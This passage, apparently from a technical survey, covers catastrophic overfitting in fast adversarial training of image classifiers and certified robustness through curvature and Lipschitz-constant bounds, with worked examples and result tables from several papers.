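A negative remainder causes a different problem. Suppose that along the attack direction the loss starts with slope s and has constant curvature −c. The loss then rises to a peak at distance s/c and falls back to its starting value at 2s/c. A one-step attack that goes further than 2s/c lowers the loss, even though a shorter step would have raised it.

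### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained with FGSM can learn to produce this shape. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For about 22 epochs, its accuracy under FGSM and PGD stayed close, and the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the FGSM loss. Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong, Rice and Kolter had named this collapse catastrophic overfitting earlier that year. Someone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would think the network had become much more robust.

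The altered images can become easier to classify than the clean ones. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with FGSM on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network correctly classified 36.6% of clean test images and 88.2% of FGSM examples, but almost none of the PGD examples. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the network may have learned to infer the label from the change.

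Teymourian and colleagues also attacked a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255, while its PGD accuracy was below 0.2% at all three budgets. The 3/255 step did more damage than the 5/255 step because the loss has a hump between the clean image and the one-step attack. In their account, the loss is close to linear early in training. Shortly before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to wrap around the clean image and the attacked image, leaving a strongly curved region between them. The network then begins to misclassify points in that region, which PGD can find with its smaller steps. Further training on attacks that overshoot the region makes the distortion worse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer, so depth is not the cause. One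 filter was enough to make the loss highly nonlinear around an input.

The first remedy was a random start. Wong, Rice and Kolter moved each pixel by a random amount of up to ε, took a step of 1.25ε in the gradient-sign direction, and clipped the result to the budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, this raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0% again. They argue that the randomness helps only because it shortens the change, and a shorter change leaves a smaller remainder. After clipping, the average Euclidean length is about 0.89 times that of a full FGSM step. To test this explanation, they trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255. With early stopping, which uses the network saved before a collapse, this gave 45.35% accuracy under a strong PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35%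 for a full FGSM step.

Length can't fully explain the collapse, because N-FGSM, a later variant, makes longer changes yet resists it better. N-FGSM's changes are longer because it draws its starting noise from a range twice as wide and skips the clipping. Teymourian and colleagues attribute its resistance to variety in the size of the step. If the size is always the same, the network can fit that size alone, which they call epsilon overfitting. But variety isn't necessary if the search takes several steps. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced every pixel in PGD training to change by exactly ε, robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

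### Penalising the bend

One group of remedies adds a measure of curvature to the training loss.

Curvature regularisation (CURE), which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the input gradient at x with the gradient a short step away in the FGSM direction. For a unit direction z and a small step h, the difference ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) is approximately hHz, where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. Penalising the squared length of this difference therefore reduces the curvature of the loss along z without computing the full Hessian. Each update requires computing gradients at two points and differentiating through them.

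Local linearity regularisation (LLR), from Qin and colleagues in 2019, penalises the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the budget. This gap is the remainder, measured at full distance instead of close to x. But finding it requires an iterative search, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimate that this takes about as much computation as PGD training. They also report that neither penalty made networks more robust than standard adversarial training did.

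Their own method, GradAlign, keeps FGSM training and adds the penalty

λ(1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))),

where η is a random point within the budget and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the loss is linear throughout the budget, the gradients agree and the penalty is zero. If they are at right angles, the penalty is λ. The cosine detects only turning: if the gradient doubles in length between the two points without changing direction, the loss is curved but the penalty is still zero. In their experiments, FGSM with GradAlign did not collapse at larger budgets and came close to ten-step PGD training.

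GradAlign is slow because the penalty contains gradients, so training it requires double backpropagation. ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, needs only loss values. It draws two random points a and b within the budget and a random point between them, c = (1 − t)a + tb, and penalises

( L(c) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b) )².

For a linear loss, the bracket is zero. For a loss with constant curvature C along the line from a to b, the bracket is −½C t(1 − t)‖a − b‖², so the penalty grows with the square of the curvature. Teymourian and colleagues saw penalty values around 10²⁰ on wide networks, which caused numerical overflow and stopped training.

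### Adapting the one-step attack

The other remedies leave the loss function alone and change the attack.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, noticed that the collapse is common when training uses the maximum norm and largely absent with the Euclidean norm. Their method, lp-FGSM, takes a single step measured in a norm between the two:

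δ = ε sign(g) · |g/‖g‖_q|^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where the absolute value and the power apply to each coordinate separately. At p = 2 the change points along the gradient, and as p grows it approaches FGSM. For a gradient of (1, 0.01), FGSM moves both pixels by ε, although the second hardly affects the loss. The change is about ε(1, 0.86) at p = 32 and ε(1, 0.22) at p = 4.

No fixed p worked everywhere. At 8/255, values of 32 and above eventually caused a collapse on CIFAR-10, while p = 2 and p = 4 were stable but gave only 20–40% accuracy under PGD. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose p separately for each image, using the participation ratio (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)². This ratio measures how many coordinates contribute appreciably to the gradient, from 1 if only one does to d if all are equal in size. Dividing the ratio by d and taking the square root gives the cosine of the angle between the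 gradient and its sign vector, so when a few coordinates dominate the gradient, the FGSM step points far from the steepest direction. The method then lowers p to reduce that angle.

In their measurements, the participation ratio dropped sharply just as the collapse began, and they conclude that concentrated gradients cause the collapse. But lowering p also shortens the change to the input, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already shown helps by itself. Either effect could therefore explain why lp-FGSM succeeds.

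SORA instead adjusts the length of the step, using the parabola described at the start of this section. Let v = sign(g) be the attack direction. The slope of the loss in that direction is ‖g‖₁ at the starting point, and after a step of size α it is v·g′, where g′ is the gradient at the new point. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero at

α\* = α / (1 − v·g′/‖g‖₁).

For example, if the slope falls from 1 to −1 over a step of 8/255, the peak is halfway along, at α\* = (8/255)/2 = 4/255. If the slope has not fallen, there is no peak ahead and the method uses the largest step it allows.

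Both gradients require almost no extra computation. The attack already computes g, and the parameter update already backpropagates through the network at the altered image, so extending that pass to the input gives g′. Because g′ is available only after the attack ends, SORA applies the estimate to the next batch.

1. Add random noise of up to ε to each pixel and compute g there.
2. Draw a separate step for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and the current α\*, and move the pixel in the direction of v.
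3. Clip the image to the valid range of pixel values, but not to the budget.
4. Update the parameters on this image and keep g′.
5. Update a moving average of v·g′/‖g‖₁, and use it to set α\* for the next batch, with a fixed constant of 0.02 in place of α and a cap of 2ε.

In an ablation on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the full method reached 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 45.35% without the random steps in line 2 and to 17.23% without the adaptive α\*. The benefit therefore comes mostly from avoiding overshooting, and very little from the per-pixel variety.

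The same two gradients provide a warning signal, PertAlign, which is the cosine of the angle between g and g′. For small steps, 1 − PertAlign is about half the squared length of the component of αHv/‖g‖ perpendicular to g. PertAlign measures the change in gradient along the attack direction, while GradAlign's cosine uses a random direction. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3,825, which left about 50 updates, enough time to switch to a multi-step attack. Teymourian and colleagues say that PertAlign gives an earlier warning than other measures, but GradAlign's cosine and ELLE's penalty started to move at the same time in that run. PertAlign's clearer advantage is that it requires no extra passes through the network.

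GradAlign, ELLE, lp-FGSM and SORA all still train on images altered by a one-step search for an attack. They save computation by making that search faster or more reliable.

### Accuracy and training cost

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty fast methods and tested them with the same architecture and training schedule. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results beside those of Teymourian and colleagues, who trained a similar network for fewer epochs. Accuracies are under AutoAttack at 8/255, and times are total GPU seconds for training.

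| Training | CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao | Seconds | CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues | PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 1,902 | 42.48% | 1.03% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 43.95% | 1.90% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 42.49% | 0.77% |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 2,943 | 40.63% | 34.60% |
| SORA | not tested | not tested | 43.83% | 35.54% |
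| Multi-step PGD | 50.49% | 7,027 | 46.15% | 50.70% |

The two FGSM figures for CIFAR-10 differ so much because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, and this choice hides a later collapse. In their benchmark, ELLE's average has a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which they take as a sign of catastrophic overfitting.

GradAlign gained only 0.2 points over N-FGSM and took almost three times as long to train. On Tiny ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, longer than the 28,573 seconds for multi-step PGD training. Teymourian and colleagues list GradAlign at three forward and two backward passes per batch, against eleven of each for ten-step PGD, but these counts are misleading because they leave out the extra computation for double backpropagation.

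Methods that do equally well on CIFAR-10 can fail on other data. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM and GradAlign collapsed, and none of the five penalty weights that Teymourian and colleagues tried for GradAlign gave more than 8.65% accuracy even under ten-step PGD. SORA held up there with the same settings it used elsewhere. Training with two-step PGD reached 40.84%, about five points above SORA, but required one more forward and one more backward pass per batch. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the largest step allowed, so its step size rarely changed, and its accuracy was about the same as N-FGSM's. With a wide network on Tiny ImageNet, SORA reached 14.31%, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM.

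The main evidence for lp-FGSM comes from ImageNet. Mehouachi and Jabari fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 15 epochs and attacked it with 50-step PGD. They took the results for the other methods from an earlier paper.

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| FGSM, random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
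| lp-FGSM | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

The method makes no difference at 2/255 but gains two to three points over N-FGSM at the larger budgets. Mehouachi and Jabari also ran it in Pan and Yao's benchmark, where it required 1.02 times as much compute as FGSM training. A version with a noisy start and an additional consistency term reached 49.62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, less than a point below multi-step PGD. Because of these additions, the result can't be attributed to the adaptive norm alone.

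All these remedies assume that the attack points in roughly the right direction and that only its size or the curvature of the loss needs correcting. This is false for sparse attacks, which may change a few pixels by any amount. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) found that one-step training against such attacks collapses because the attack changes the wrong pixels. Making the changes smaller did not reveal the missed adversarial examples, and neither GradAlign nor adaptive step sizes solved the problem.

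### A quadratic bound in the logits

The curvature of the loss with respect to the input is hard to bound because it depends on every layer of the network. The cross-entropy is much simpler as a function of the logits, the class scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) therefore applies Taylor's theorem to the loss as a function of the logits instead of the input.

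Let z be the logits of the clean image, z′ those of the altered image, and Δ = z′ − z. Write π for the vector of class probabilities and e for the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy ℓ with respect to the logits is π − e, and its Hessian is diag(π) − ππᵀ, where diag(π) is the diagonal matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. No direction has a curvature above ½, for any network and any number of classes:

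1. For any vector u, the product uᵀ(diag(π) − ππᵀ)u is the variance of a random number that equals uᵢ with probability πᵢ.
2. The variance of a number that always lies between m and M is at most (M − m)²/4.
3. With M and m the largest and smallest entries of u, (M − m)² ≤ 2(M² + m²) ≤ 2‖u‖₂².
4. The variance is therefore at most ½‖u‖₂².

Putting this into the remainder gives

ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + (π − e)·Δ + ¼‖Δ‖₂².

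Suppose there are two classes, with the correct one listed first, and the attack moves the logits from (2, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The clean probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, so the clean loss is 0.127 and its gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.119, 0.119). The change in the logits is Δ = (−1.5, 0.5), with squared length 2.5.

- First-order estimate: 0.127 + 0.238 = 0.365.
- True loss: log 2 = 0.693.
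- Quadratic bound: 0.365 + 2.5/4 = 0.990.

The linear estimate is about half the true loss, and the bound exceeds the true loss, as it must. Part of the excess arises because the two logits fell by 0.5 on average. Shifting all logits equally changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so this common shift can be removed from Δ, which would lower the bound to 0.865.

The inequality bounds the loss only at the altered image that produced z′. If another allowed change led to logits of (−1, 1), the loss there would be 2.127, more than twice the bound. The method of You and Lee takes the altered image from an existing attack, so training still depends on that attack to find a damaging change. The method replaces the loss that the network then minimises with one that includes the clean loss and a penalty on how far the logits move, so the network has to keep its outputs stable even where the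 attack fails to raise the loss.

They tested two schedules with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one that uses the bound throughout and one that shifts gradually from the bound to the ordinary adversarial loss. Using the bound throughout raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.17% to 47.00%, and increased training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. GradAlign's accuracy rose from 45.75% to 47.33%, and ten-step PGD's from 48.33% to 49.91%. Clean accuracy fell in all three cases, by as much as 3.2 points for GradAlign. FGSM with a random start dropped from 43.34% to 38.48% under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy fell by 13 points. You and Lee explain that its attacks are often weak or misleading, so the bound smooths the loss in the wrong places.

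### Certificates from a global curvature bound

To cover every change within the budget, the curvature bound has to apply to the whole network and hold across the input space. Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi developed certificates of this kind in 2020. The simplest version of the argument works with the margin m(x) instead of the loss. If the curvature of the margin never goes below −K in any direction at any input, then Taylor's theorem gives, for every δ of Euclidean length at most r,

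m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − r‖∇m(x)‖₂ − ½Kr².

The prediction cannot change while the right-hand side is positive, which certifies every radius below

( √(‖∇m(x)‖₂² + 2K m(x)) − ‖∇m(x)‖₂ ) / K.

With a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 1, the linear approximation predicts a distance of 2 to the boundary. The certified radius is 1.24 if K = 1 and 0.54 if K = 10. Unlike You and Lee's bound, this calculation does not use an attack, so a weak search cannot make it wrong.

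The drawback of this correction is that it requires a bound on the constant K, which has to be computed from all the network's weights, whereas You and Lee's ½ is the same for every network. The network also needs smooth activation functions, since no finite K covers the jumps in a ReLU network's slope. And because K must hold at every input, a single sharply curved region shrinks the certified radius everywhere, even around inputs where the margin is almost linear.

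## Measuring and penalising the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant bounds the slope of the scores rather than their curvature, so a ReLU network has one even though its slopes change abruptly. Certifying the prediction at x then requires only the margin at x and one Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

### The certificate for several classes

If a network has Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm and classifies x correctly with margin M, the safe radius of M/(√2 L) mentioned earlier follows in four steps.

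1. A change δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂.
2. Pick any rival class. If the correct class's score changes by a and the rival's by b, then a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂².
3. The correct class's lead over the rival changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), the lead shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖₂.
4. Every lead starts at M or more, so the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖₂ < M/(√2 L).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) extends the argument to other norms. If the same p-norm measures both inputs and scores, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1−1/p), which is 2 for the maximum norm.

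Treating each incorrect class separately gives a larger safe radius. If z_y is the correct class's score, z_i is the score of incorrect class i, and L_i is the Lipschitz constant of the difference z_y − z_i, the safe radius is the smallest value of (z_y − z_i)/L_i over all incorrect classes. If the final layer is linear and has a row of weights w_i for each class, L_i is at most ‖w_y − w_i‖₂ times the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers. When two classes have similar rows, their scores mostly move together, and L_i can be far below √2 L.

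### The layer product

The simplest bound on L comes from the fact that Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into another. In the Euclidean norm, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, which is its largest singular value, or the most that it can stretch any vector. A ReLU has constant 1. A network with k linear layers and ReLUs between them therefore satisfies

L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_k‖₂.

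Other components need their own factors. A residual block, which adds its input to the output of some layers φ, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of φ. Batch normalisation rescales each channel, so it can undo any limit on the weights before it. Dot-product attention, the core of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

Power iteration estimates a spectral norm without a full matrix decomposition.

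1. Start from a random vector u of length 1.
2. Compute v = Wu. The length of v is the current estimate.
3. Replace u by Wᵀv, rescaled to length 1, and go back to step 2.

Each round multiplies the component of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the most stretched direction soon dominates. For the matrix diag(2, 0.5), starting from u = (1, 1)/√2 gives estimates of 1.458 and then 1.996 for the largest singular value, which is 2.

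These estimates approach the norm from below, because no vector of length 1 can stretch by more than the norm. A certificate that used them uncorrected could therefore be false, although Luo and colleagues describe power iteration as an upper-bound estimate. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, add a correction based on how much the estimate changed in the last round. The corrected bound from a single random start holds with a probability of just over 20%, but the largest of the corrected bounds from 128 starts fails with probability below 10⁻¹².

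Training needs less precision. The weights change little between updates, so one round per update is enough if u carries over from the previous update. This takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. Automatic differentiation computes Wᵀv as the gradient of ½‖Wu‖₂² with respect to u, without constructing the large matrix of a convolution.

### Loose bounds and a hard problem

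The layer product can be much too large. Take a first layer diag(2, 0.5), a ReLU, and a second layer diag(0.5, 2). Both layers have spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But the network turns (x₁, x₂) into

( 0.5 · max(0, 2x₁), 2 · max(0, 0.5x₂) ) = ( max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂) ),

which is just a ReLU, with constant 1. The certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give. Ten such pairs in a row still have constant 1, while the bound exceeds a million.

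The bound is too large here because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) refined the product to account for how these directions line up. If the directions in successive wide layers were independent and random, each of the nine junctions between ten layers would lower the bound by a factor of about π, so the original product would be about 30,000 times too large. Layers in trained networks are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

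Virmaux and Scaman also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. A ReLU network is linear wherever the set of active units stays the same, and L is the most that any of these linear maps stretches a vector. With n units, there can be up to 2ⁿ such sets. A network that adds up the outputs of n ReLU units with weight vectors w₁, …, w_n shows why no known shortcut avoids this. Its gradient is the sum of the active units' weight vectors. If the vectors are linearly independent, every combination of active units occurs somewhere, so L is the length of the longest such sum.

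For any graph with n nodes, we can choose the vectors so that w_i·w_j is −1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 if not, and so that w_i·w_i is the number of edges at node i plus a tiny amount that keeps the vectors independent. The squared length of a sum then equals the number of edges between active and inactive nodes, apart from the tiny amounts. Computing L would therefore give the largest number of edges that can be cut by splitting the nodes into two groups. This is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. Luo and colleagues cite a result by Jordan and Dimakis that even approximating L is hard, assuming that satisfiability problems take exponential time.

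### Penalising the constant alone

The early training methods act on the weights or gradients and leave the margin to the ordinary loss. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) add (λ/2) Σ‖W_k‖₂², the sum of the squared spectral norms of the layers, to the loss. Parseval networks, which Cissé and colleagues introduced the same year, use a penalty proportional to

‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

for each layer, where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when all singular values of W equal 1. In practice, each ordinary update precedes a small correction, W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW. This changes a singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), so values above 1 fall and values below 1 rise. The correction only pulls the layers towards orthogonality, whereas the next section covers layers that are orthogonal by construction.

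Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) instead penalise differences between the gradients of the class scores. For n training images and K classes, their cross-Lipschitz penalty is

(1/(nK²)) Σ_x Σ_i Σ_j ‖∇z_i(x) − ∇z_j(x)‖₂².

This penalty resembles the Jacobian penalty, but it ignores any part of the gradient that all classes share, because adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the prediction. It doesn't bound the Lipschitz constant L, because it measures gradients only at the training images. The paper's certificate uses the largest difference between class-score gradients anywhere in a ball around the input x, and the paper derives a guaranteed bound on that difference only for networks with one hidden layer.

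A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a classifier robust. As with the gradient penalty, shrinking every score by the same factor lowers the constant but changes neither the predictions nor the certified radius, because the margin shrinks equally. It also lowers the spectral and cross-Lipschitz penalties, and only the cross-entropy, which rises as a correct network's scores shrink, stops training from lowering them this way. Parseval networks avoid the problem by keeping the scale of each layer near 1, but their penalty does not reward a large margin either.

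Tsuzuku and colleagues compared these approaches with a method that does. They trained 16-layer residual networks on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and attacked them with 100 iterations of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. The table gives accuracy for changes of three sizes, measured by Euclidean distance.

| Size of change | Lipschitz-margin training | Spectral norm penalty | Parseval network | Weight decay |
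|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 96.38% | 98.27% | 98.30% | 98.31% |
| 0.2 | 86.90% | 73.66% | 71.35% | 72.38% |
| 0.5 | 55.11% | 20.35% | 17.92% | 20.98% |
| 1.0 | 17.69% | 1.39% | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The Parseval and spectral penalties did no better than weight decay overall. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because neither penalty enlarges the margin and batch normalisation cancels the limit on the weights. Their own method includes batch normalisation when calculating the Lipschitz constant L. These accuracies are upper bounds because they come from a single attack without restarts, but the differences between them are large.

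### Penalising the constant relative to the margin

Lipschitz-margin training builds the certificate into the loss. Before the softmax, it adds √2 εL to the score of every wrong class, where ε is the radius to certify. The cross-entropy becomes

log( 1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp( z_i + √2 εL − z_y ) ).

All the exponents are negative exactly when the certificate covers radius ε. Rescaling the scores cannot change the signs of the exponents, so shrinking the network's output no longer helps. If ε is very large, the best network gives every input the same scores.

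GloRo networks, from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), leave the class scores alone and add one more output, ⊥, which stands for "not certified". If j is the predicted class, the extra score is

z_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of ( z_i + εL_ji ),

where L_ji is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of z_j − z_i. When z_j is still the highest score, no change within ε can alter the prediction, and otherwise the network abstains. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy on all K + 1 outputs. Since no training image has the label ⊥, the network lowers the loss by making certified predictions.

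The Lipschitz-margin and GloRo losses are usually close. Suppose the scores are (3, 1, 0), the first class is correct, L = 1 and ε = 1. The ordinary cross-entropy is 0.170. Lipschitz-margin training raises the wrong scores to 2.414 and 1.414, for a loss of 0.566. With L_ji = √2, GloRo adds a fourth score of 2.414, for a loss of 0.555. The certified radius, 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, already exceeds ε, but both methods still push the margin wider.

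Instead of fixing a radius in advance, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, reward a larger radius directly. For correctly classified images they add λg(R) to the cross-entropy, where g is a decreasing function and

R = −(1/t) log Σ_{i≠y} exp( −t (z_y − z_i)/L_i ).

This is a smooth version of the smallest (z_y − z_i)/L_i. It never exceeds the certified radius and falls short of it by at most log(K − 1)/t, or 0.22 for ten classes and t = 10. Unlike the plain minimum, it depends on every rival class, so they all contribute to the training gradient. Rescaling the scores leaves R unchanged. However, if the bounds on L_i are too high, the penalty restricts the network more than the desired radius requires.

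### Choosing the constant during training

Another option is to build the network so that its layer product equals a chosen L, then train it with ordinary cross-entropy. Rescaling a trained network doesn't affect its robustness, but the choice of L matters during training because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the scores. When L is small, the network can't assign very high probabilities to the correct classes, so training still favours wider margins even for correctly classified images. When L is large, the loss can be low even if the margins are small relative to L.

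In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) choose L so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. They call this calibration, which differs from the calibration of a surrogate loss. After each epoch, they find the number T that minimises cross-entropy on held-out images when the scores are divided by T. A value above 1 means that the network is overconfident. They then replace L by L/T and continue training. On CIFAR-10, starting from values between 0.01 and 10, the final values of L differed by less than 3%.

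Their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice matters. Certified accuracy is measured at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and the AutoAttack figures use a budget of 0.5.

| Training | Clean | Certified at 0.14 | AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
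| L = 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |
| LiST | 86.59% | 34.52% | 43.29% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 63.06% | 53.04% |
| PGD adversarial training | 86.99% | none | 61.88% |

LiST alone settled at L ≈ 34.7, far above the value that gives the best certificates. Its certified accuracy is uncertain, because Chiron and colleagues report 25.78% elsewhere for what appears to be the same setting. The version with an offset subtracts 3 from the correct class's score during training. This has the same effect on the softmax as adding 3 to every other score, so for a given L the method is Lipschitz-margin training with √2 εL = 3.

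With the offset, LiST certified 0.9 points more images than L = 4 did, but lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy improved more clearly, falling from 13.5 points to 1.2. Compared with LiST without the offset, adversarial training had similar clean accuracy and did much better under attack, but it provides no certificate.

### Do such bounds restrict networks too much?

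In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argue that the layer product rules out functions that a robust classifier may need. They accept that a function with a small constant can be robust. If inputs of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with constant 2/c classifies all of them correctly under every change smaller than c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 0.392 away in the maximum norm. A suitable function could therefore withstand changes of about 50/255 on those images, six times the usual budget. Huster and colleagues concede that the function in their proof, which relies on the nearest stored examples, would probably generalise badly.

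Their counterexample is the absolute value |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. A ReLU network computes it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer has weights (1, −1) and the second has weights (1, 1), each with spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. No other ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes |x| has a smaller product. If unit i has incoming weight a_i and outgoing weight c_i, a slope of 1 for large positive x and −1 for large negative x requires Σ|a_i c_i| ≥ 2, and this sum never exceeds the product of the two layers' norms.

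For the maximum norm, Huster and colleagues proved a limit that holds at any depth. Along a line through the input space, the sizes of all the changes in a network's slope, plus the absolute slopes at both ends, add up to at most twice the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but its total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the product must be at least 2. A sine wave also has constant 1, but its slope never stops changing, so no finite product is enough to approximate it everywhere. They extend the limit to the Euclidean norm through the inequality ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖_∞, where ‖W‖_∞ is the layer's constant in the maximum norm. This inequality is false in general. For the column (1, 1), the left side is √2 and the right side is 1. The |x| example still holds in the Euclidean norm, but the general limit has not been proved there.

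They also penalised the layer product in a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST. A stronger penalty enlarged the certified region up to a point, after which it only lowered clean accuracy. The certificates were about as weak on training images as on test images, which suggests that the networks were too restricted, not simply overfitted.

### Tighter bounds

Semidefinite bounds use more information about the ReLU. If a unit's input changes by d and its output by e, the layer product uses only the fact that |e| ≤ |d|. But e also has the same sign as d, so e(d − e) ≥ 0. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and others introduced in 2019, gives each unit a weight t_i ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ such that

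(output change)² − ρ (input change)² + 2 Σ t_i e_i(d_i − e_i) ≤ 0

for all possible values of the changes, where the first two terms are squared Euclidean lengths. The sum is never negative for a real ReLU, so the output change is at most √ρ times the input change. Finding the best ρ and t_i is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

In the two-layer diagonal example, suppose the first input coordinate changes by u. Then d = 2u and the output changes by 0.5e. With t = 0.25 and ρ = 1, the left-hand side is

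0.25e² − u² + 0.5e(2u − e) = −(u − 0.5e)²,

which is never positive. The second coordinate works in the same way with t = 4, so LipSDP gives the exact constant of 1. It also gives exactly 1 for |x|, with both weights equal to 1, which answers Huster and colleagues' simplest counterexample.

Like an earlier semidefinite bound for two-layer networks, LipSDP is loose when two units can never be active together, because it ignores the biases. For example, max(0, x − 1) − max(0, −x − 1) is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 elsewhere. Changing both biases to +1 gives a function with slope 2 between −1 and 1, so any bound that ignores biases must be at least 2 for both functions.

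The other difficulty is the memory needed to compute tighter bounds. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) compares GloRo with LipDiff, which reformulates the semidefinite problem for use in gradient training. On CIFAR-10, LipDiff reached a Lipschitz bound of 14.8, compared with 35.5 for GloRo, but needed 60 GB of memory rather than half a gigabyte. On ImageNet, LipDiff's bound was about 52,500, so certifying a radius of 0.5 would require a margin of about 37,000. The comparison does not include margins, so the smaller bounds do not show that any of these networks is more robust.

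Their own faster method constrains each layer separately, and only along a few random directions. They justify it with a theorem that equates the semidefinite bound with the layer product, but the diagonal example contradicts this theorem. When the method's bound is valid, it is therefore no tighter than the layer product, and it can be invalid if a layer stretches a direction that the random ones barely cover.

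Fazlyab and colleagues offer a compromise that takes less computation. Since max(0, x) = ½x + ½|x|, a network with one hidden layer is the sum of a linear part, ½W₂W₁x, and a remainder whose Lipschitz constant is at most ½‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂. This gives the bound ½(‖W₂W₁‖₂ + ‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂), which is 2.5 for the diagonal example. The bound is never larger than the layer product, and a recursive version covers deeper networks.

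### Local constants and training against the bound

A certificate at x needs a Lipschitz constant only for a ball around x. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the steep slopes beyond a distance of 1 limited the global certificate to a radius of 0.2. Within a distance of 1, the constant is 1, so the score, which is 2 at the centre, stays positive. The certified radius is then 1, close to the true distance of 1.1.

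Luo and colleagues describe several ways to find such local constants. Fast-Lip identifies the ReLUs that stay on or off throughout the ball and bounds the effect of the rest. LipMIP finds the exact constant by integer programming, but only for small networks. CLEVER samples gradients in the ball and estimates the largest by extrapolation, which is fast but gives no certificate. All of these methods require a new calculation for each input, whereas a single global constant applies to every input.

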